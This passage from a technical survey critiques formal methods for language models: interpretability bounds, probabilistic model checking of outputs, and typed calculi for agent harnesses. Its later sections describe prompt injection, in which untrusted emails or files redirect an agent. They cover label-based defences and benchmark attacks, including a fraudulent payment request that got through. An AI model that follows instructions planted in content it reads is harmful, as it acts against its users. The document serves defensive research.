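Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, work with models of up to about two billion parameters but prove something more modest. Researchers often interpret a layer by training a simpler stand-in for it and reading features off the stand-in. Ladner and Althoff ask how far the stand-in can depart from the real layer when someone replaces words in the input with synonyms. For a set of internal states H, they look for the smallest δ for which a verifier can prove

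|layer(h) − stand-in(h)| ≤ δ for every h in H

in each coordinate. For an early layer of GPT-2, they proved a typical bound below 1 for one type of stand-in. This is about as large as the changes that synonyms cause in the model itself. The bounds were wider in later layers, arguably too wide for the features to mean anything there. Retraining one stand-in with the verifier in mind reduced its bound by about 90%.

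Even after this retraining, they could prove that only two or three of the twenty strongest features survive a change of synonyms. Some of the instability seems to come from GPT-2, whose next-token prediction changed for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced just one word.

Each of these guarantees covers only one layer. Current verifiers can't follow a set of inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff construct H separately for each layer, from the states they collected there and everything between those states. They haven't proved that H contains every state the permitted inputs could produce.

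### Model checking the generated text

Another approach examines the texts a model could generate, without analysing how the network computes their probabilities. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, use *probabilistic model checking*, a standard method for systems that change state at random. Their tool, LLMChecker, treats each partial text as a state. From "The player won because", one transition might lead to "The player won because he", with the probability that the model gives to "he". The tool also labels each text with one or more numbers, such as a score for how positive it sounds.

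The user states a property in *probabilistic computation tree logic*, which adds probabilities to temporal logic. Two kinds of expression are enough here:

- P(F φ) is the probability that φ becomes true at some step.
- P(G φ) is the probability that φ is true at every step.

The model checker then adds up the probabilities of the relevant paths. This table gives some of the results, with the time in seconds for building and checking the states:

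| Start of the text | Model | Tokens added | Property | States | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player won because | Mistral-7B | 5 | Gender score leans male at some step | 255,085 | 48,043 | 0.0365 |
| The player won because | Genstruct-7B | 5 | Gender score leans male at some step | 28,528 | 3,289 | 0.0224 |
| The opening words of *Lolita* | Gemma-7B | 5 | Text closely matches the novel | 1,823 | 139 | 0.33 |
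| The exam was | Llama-2-7B | 4 | Sentiment is at least 30 out of 100 at some step | 690 | 119 | 0.01 |
| Our story | Gemma-2B | 10 | Readability stays above a threshold | 3,906 | 59 | 0.0158 |

The Mistral query took over thirteen hours on a server with data-centre graphics processors to examine five tokens, fewer than a normal sentence contains. The computation required grows exponentially with the length of the text. If the tool followed just three tokens at each step, there would be about 59,000 texts after ten steps and more than 10⁴⁷ after a hundred.

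### The paths that truncation leaves out

A model's vocabulary has thousands of tokens, so LLMChecker can't follow all of them even for a few steps. At each step, it keeps tokens, most probable first, until their total probability reaches a threshold α or it has k of them. The other tokens lead to a "rest" state, where the path ends.

Small losses at each step add up. If the tool keeps 0.95 of the probability at each of ten steps, it may follow as little as

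0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

of the total to the end. The thresholds in the experiments were often much lower. For the sentences about the player, α was 0.8 over five steps, which guarantees only 0.33. For the stories, it was 0.6 over ten steps, which guarantees 0.006. The limit k can reduce the coverage further, because the tool may run out of permitted tokens before it reaches α.

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb chose not to *renormalise* the probabilities (scale up those of the kept tokens so that they add up to one), in order to stay close to the model's real probabilities. This was the better choice, because it makes the result for "at some step" a lower bound on the real probability, as long as the rest state doesn't count as having the property. If the result is p and the rest states hold a total probability of u, the real probability is between p and p + u. With p = 0.03 and u = 0.40, it is between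 0.03 and 0.43. Renormalising would hide this uncertainty by giving a single figure of about 0.05.

They don't report u, and their results, which they describe as exact, are exact only for the truncated process. For Mistral, even if the fifteen-token limit never took effect, the real probability of a male-leaning text could be anywhere from 0.0365 to about 0.71. It is presumably nearer the lower end, but the calculation doesn't prove that.

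Truncation also makes it hard to compare models. Gemma-2B scored 0.0158 on the readability test and Llama-2-7B scored 0.0000. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb conclude that Gemma's text was slightly more readable. But they also found that Gemma tends to concentrate its probability on fewer tokens than Llama. With a limit of three tokens per step, the tool probably followed more of Gemma's texts to the end, which by itself would give Gemma a higher score.

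Sampling would be better for many purposes. Someone could generate 10,000 five-token continuations from Mistral and count how many lean male. If the true rate were 4%, the estimate would usually be within 0.4 percentage points of it, and the sample could include any text the model might write. Sampling doesn't give a guaranteed bound and can easily miss very rare events, but LLMChecker is likely to miss them too, because it discards improbable tokens first.

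### Who labels the texts

If computers became fast enough to follow every path, we could calculate the exact probability that a model's text has any property a program can test for. To calculate the probability that the text is false, we would need a program that labels each text as false or not, and the proof would be only as reliable as those labels.

Even the simple labels in LLMChecker go wrong. For example, "The player won because his opponent resigned" contains a male word but doesn't imply that the player is a man. If the label just counts male and female words, a proof about it only establishes something about word use, and showing bias requires a further argument.

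Labelling falsehoods is harder. Let A be the set of texts that the labelling program marks as false, and B the set of texts that are false. The probabilities of A and B can differ by as much as the probability that the model writes a mislabelled text. If we prove that A has a probability of 2%, and the program mislabels 5% of what the model writes, the real rate of falsehood could be as high as 7%. The 5% has to be the error rate on this model's own texts, weighted by how often it writes them, so we can't get it from the program's accuracy on a benchmark. If the labelling program is another language model, we have proved only how often it gives a certain label to the first model's text.

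Truth conditions belong to whole sentences, so checking partial texts can give misleading results. Suppose John has two cats and Mary has five. A model that writes the true sentence "John has three cats fewer than Mary" first produces "John has three cats", which is false. A query of the form P(F false) would count this path as a failure. Checking only complete sentences avoids the problem, much as LLMChecker's query about *Lolita* applies only to the text after the fifth token.

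When sentences have several readings, a checker can calculate the probability that the model's text fails each of the lenient and strict tests described earlier. If the probability were 0.01 for the lenient test and 0.04 for the strict one, the difference of 0.03 would be the probability that the result depends on which readings are chosen.

The other proofs need labels too. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues can bound any score that somebody has formally specified. Specifying the score was easy in their task, because they had decided that each token stands for a number, and everybody agrees which of four numbers is the largest. A similar proof that a chatbot answers questions truthfully would require someone to write down what counts as a true answer to every question. Ladner and Althoff rely on a dictionary database for the claim that their synonyms preserve meaning, but a word that is a synonym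 in one sentence may not be one in another. The names of the features they study come from automatic summaries of the inputs that activate them, so a proof that a feature stays active doesn't show that its name is right.

The difficulty doesn't arise for properties of the string itself, such as whether it contains a certain password or follows the required format for a tool call. These properties don't depend on what the text is about, and a short program can label every case correctly.

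## A formal semantics for the program around the model

Without interpreting any text, a developer can also check much of what the software around a model does, including which messages it sends, how often it retries and where it gets its data. This software, often called a *harness*, is an ordinary program, so one can give it a formal semantics and leave the model uninterpreted, as a source of text. A model with a harness that lets it act through tools is an *agent*.

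Several recent formal systems for agents do this. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) treats the model as an arbitrary function that returns programs. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) gives a model's response, a tool's output and a decision typed by a person the same role in its semantics, so a person could replace the model without changing the definitions.

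### Sending, receiving and forking

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, present the LLMbda calculus. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which programs define functions and apply them. An LLMbda program has a current conversation, which is a list of messages, and four kinds of expression act on it:

- `send e` works out the value of e and adds it to the conversation as a prompt.
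- `recv` samples a response from the model, given the conversation so far, and adds it to the conversation. The response may be code, which the program then runs.
- `fork e` works out e in a copy of the conversation, keeps the result and discards the copy.
- `clear` empties the conversation.

The symbol `@` combines sending and receiving. In one example, a program sends the model one explanation of how to extract UK postcodes, then forks the conversation for each of three addresses. Each query inherits the explanation but not the other addresses.

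Only `recv` is random. A function M gives the probability of each response after each conversation, and the calculus does not explain where these probabilities come from. A program's denotation is a distribution over its possible outcomes, where an outcome consists of a final conversation C′ and a value V. Leaving out the labels, which come later, the definition is

⟦C, e⟧(C′, V) = the sum of the weights of all runs from (C, e) to (C′, V)

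The weight of a run is the product of the probabilities of its responses. The total weight of complete runs may be less than one, because some runs stop with an error or never finish. Garby and colleagues define the denotation by adding up the weights of complete runs, whereas Scott and Strachey combine the denotations of the program's parts.

### Asking the same question twice

Here is a program that asks one question twice. (The real `@` also reports whether it could parse the response, which this version ignores.)

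```
let x = fork @"Does John have a cat? Reply yes or no." in
let y = fork @"Does John have a cat? Reply yes or no." in
[x, y]
```

Suppose the conversation starts empty, and the model replies "yes" to this question with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1. Because of the forks, the second query also starts from an empty conversation, so its probabilities don't depend on the first reply. Two yeses have probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The forks add nothing to the final conversation, so if the program returned only the number of yeses, "yes, no" and "no, yes" would lead to the same outcome, with weight 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.

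Without the forks, the model's context includes its first reply when it answers again. Suppose it then outputs "yes" with probability 0.99 if the first reply was "yes" and 0.3 if it was "no".

| Number of yeses | With forks | Without forks |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.81 | 0.891 |
| One | 0.18 | 0.039 |
| None | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The overall probability that the second reply is "yes" is now 0.891 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.921. The product rule fails because 0.9 × 0.921 is about 0.829, not 0.891.

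The forks make the two replies statistically independent, but not independent evidence about John. If the model would say "yes" with probability 0.9 whether or not he had a cat, two yeses would be no evidence of whether he had one.

### Labels and noninterference

Garby and colleagues designed the calculus to protect agents against *prompt injection*, in which text that an agent should only read changes what it does. Every value in a program has a label. In the simplest version, the label records whether the value is untrusted, secret, both or neither. When a program combines values, the result gets all of their labels. A conversation gets the labels of everything sent in it, and the model's responses get the conversation's labels. If a program uses a labelled value to choose what to do, the results that depend on that choice also get the value's label.

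A program can test these labels before it acts. For example, a tool for sending email can stop the run if the subject or body is labeled untrusted. The agent can still have the model read an untrusted email in a forked and cleared conversation, which keeps the label out of the main conversation.

The main theorem is a form of *noninterference*. Suppose two versions of a program differ only in their untrusted data. If both always finish, every result without the "untrusted" label has the same probability in both. The same holds for secret data and results that aren't labelled secret. The theorem covers every program in the calculus, including programs that run code written by the model, as long as they don't use an exception described below.

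The theorem is *termination-insensitive*, which means that untrusted data may still affect whether the program finishes. Suppose an agent reads an email and then chooses one of two trusted subject lines:

| Email | "Reminder" | "Cancelled" | Doesn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

To compare two emails, we take the larger of their two probabilities for each subject line and add the results. For the first and second emails, the total is 0.65 + 0.30 = 0.95. Since this is at most one, unfinished runs could account for the whole difference between the emails, and the theorem allows that difference. For the first and third, the total is 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30, which the theorem rules out. The more often runs finish, the closer the two emails' probabilities must be.

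The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent gets its work done, because it would still hold if an email always stopped the agent from finishing. Runs that a label test stops also count as unfinished. The theorem doesn't cover how long a run takes either, because the denotation doesn't record running time.

Agents sometimes have to act on untrusted data, so the expression `endorse` lets a program relabel such data as trusted. For instance, a program might have the model sort an email into one of a few fixed categories and then endorse the category. This weakens the protection against untrusted data, but a second theorem shows that endorsing can't weaken the protection of secrets.

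### What Lean has checked

Garby and colleagues wrote their definitions and proofs in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Lean has checked both noninterference theorems and a theorem about the interpreter, the program that runs LLMbda code. The interpreter theorem covers the case where we draw a response to every possible query in advance, at random according to M, and run the interpreter with those responses. Each outcome then has exactly the probability that the denotation gives it. This serves as an adequacy theorem because it connects the denotation with what happens when the program runs.

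The interpreter is written in Lean, so the program that Lean checked is the one that runs the agents. The proofs do not cover the network request to a real model, and they represent the model as a function of the conversation. A service that remembered earlier conversations would violate this assumption, because `fork` and `clear` would no longer separate one query from another. Developers must also label data sources correctly and put tests on the tools that need them.

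### The banking benchmark

To test whether such an agent is useful, Garby and colleagues wrote one called Randori and ran it on the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. This part has sixteen user tasks and nine attacks. They ran each of the 144 combinations three times with each of three models, GPT-5.2, Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5. Randori resisted the attack in all but two of the 1,296 runs.

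The labels account for only part of this success. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the agent's plan never includes the actions that the attack requires, so the attack generally fails without any label test. CaMeL, an earlier system that also tracks where data came from, resisted the attack in 617 of the 622 attacked runs it completed, even with its policy checks switched off. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about how well label tests work, and the theorem is the better reason to rely on them.

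The next table gives the percentage of user tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori, labels always enforced | 75.0 | 64.6 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5 | 37.5 |

Garby and colleagues conclude that Randori is as useful as CaMeL with its checks turned off, within the margin of error. With only sixteen tasks, that margin is about 20 percentage points either way. In the attacked runs with MiMo, where the margins are smaller, CaMeL without checks completed 72.2% of the user tasks and Randori completed 59.5%, so enforcing the labels may make Randori less useful.

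Randori has a large advantage over CaMeL when CaMeL's checks are on, but the two systems aren't equally strict. Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and its plans may endorse untrusted data. When Garby and colleagues removed the ability to endorse, Randori's score without attacks fell from 75.0% to 62.5% with Qwen and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo.

### A typed calculus for agent configurations

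Developers often describe an agent in a configuration file that lists a model, a prompt, some tools and a maximum number of steps. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) translates such files into a typed lambda calculus of the same name. A *type* specifies what kind of value an expression takes or returns. A call to a model, for example, takes a string and returns a string.

Liu proves *type safety*, which means that a program following the typing rules either returns a value of the expected type or stops at an explicit check. Liu also proves that a loop with a limit of n rounds always ends, provided that every call to a model or tool returns. Liu adds that the loop ends within n rounds, but this is true only if each round restarts the loop at most once, which the typing rules don't require. If each round restarts it twice, a loop with a limit of 20 can run for 2²⁰ − 1 rounds, which is over a million.

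An ordinary agent loop restarts once per round, so the limit holds there. Liu uses it to calculate that 20 steps at $0.01 a call cost at most $0.20. But a round usually includes a call to the model and another to a tool, and Liu's experiments allow for two calls. If each costs $0.01, the limit is $0.40.

Liu reports checking the main theorems in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. The proofs assume that a model always gives the same response to the same input, so they don't cover the two queries about John's cat, which LLMbda handles.

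Liu also built a checker that looks for missing parts in configuration files. Of 835 files from GitHub, 94.1% were *structurally incomplete*, meaning that they lacked something the calculus requires, such as a prompt or a tool for ending the loop. The missing part is often in the Python code that accompanies the file, so an incomplete file doesn't necessarily mean a broken agent. More than half of the files were for CrewAI, a framework whose users define tools in Python.

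Liu inspected 50 of the reported errors in files for other frameworks and found that the part was really missing in only 27, a precision of 54%. When the checker also read the Python code, its precision rose to 96% on this sample and was 100% on a larger sample of 175. But for the CrewAI files in the larger sample, Liu judged the reports from general knowledge of the framework and didn't inspect each file. After Liu refined the rule about ending loops, 88 files still had no visible way to end the loop. That count is a better guide to how many files have a serious problem of this kind.

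The 54% doesn't contradict Liu's theorem that every error the checker reports is a real defect. The theorem is about the formula that Liu's software derives from a file, and the formula may leave out part of the agent. Liu couldn't prove the translation correct, because nobody has given the configuration files a formal semantics of their own, so Liu tested the implementation on 125 cases instead, and it passed them all. *Harness Engineering as Categorical Architecture* (2026) describes λ_A's guarantees as complementary to its own aim, which is to show that an agent's properties survive compilation.

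### Proofs without a theory of meaning

These proofs don't depend on whether a model's words mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept all of the theorems, and so could the externalists they argue against. The noninterference theorems hold for any M, including one that picks every token at random, so nobody has to prove them again for each new model. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) similarly separates a model's ability to handle content from the resources the harness uses.

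Labels for where data came from are also easier to assign than labels for falsehood, because software can usually assign them without interpreting the text. For the same reason, a trusted value can be false. If a program puts the question about John's cat in a conversation that contains only trusted messages, the reply is trusted too, but it can be wrong without violating any theorem.

The proofs can't show that a model understood an instruction either. *LACUNA* (2026) describes a system that compiles each piece of code a model writes and runs it only if it has the expected type and uses only what it is allowed to. Its list of limitations begins "Well-typed is not correct." If a user asks an agent to email Ann, code that emails Ben can have the same type as code that emails Ann.

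Randori's two failures illustrate this limit. In both, the user asked the agent to make a payment according to a file that contained a fraudulent request. The agent had to endorse the file's contents to do what the user wanted. Without endorsement, the label test would have blocked the fraudulent payment, but also a genuine one. Telling them apart requires judging the file's contents, which Garby and colleagues regard as outside the scope of such defences.

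One can add checks on content. Liu's calculus includes checks that test a result before passing it on, and *LACUNA* proposes types that state properties of the result. Such a check can ensure that a payment is below $100, but a check that an answer is true faces the same labelling problem as model checking. In *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling*, Jia, Kawaharazuka and Okada (2026) appeal to compositional semantics when they model an agent's prompts, but their formulas describe how to assemble a prompt's text and don't assign it truth conditions.

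A harness can sometimes make a sentence true without anyone interpreting the model's words. Suppose an administrator must approve every tool call. A developer could make each tool require an approval that names the call and is labeled as coming from an administrator. If the labels are correct and every tool has this check, each call in the log will have an earlier approval. This also rules out the late approvals that the earlier formula allowed. If the model then reports that every call was approved, the report is true on the reading Each, but the evidence for it comes from the program rather than the report.
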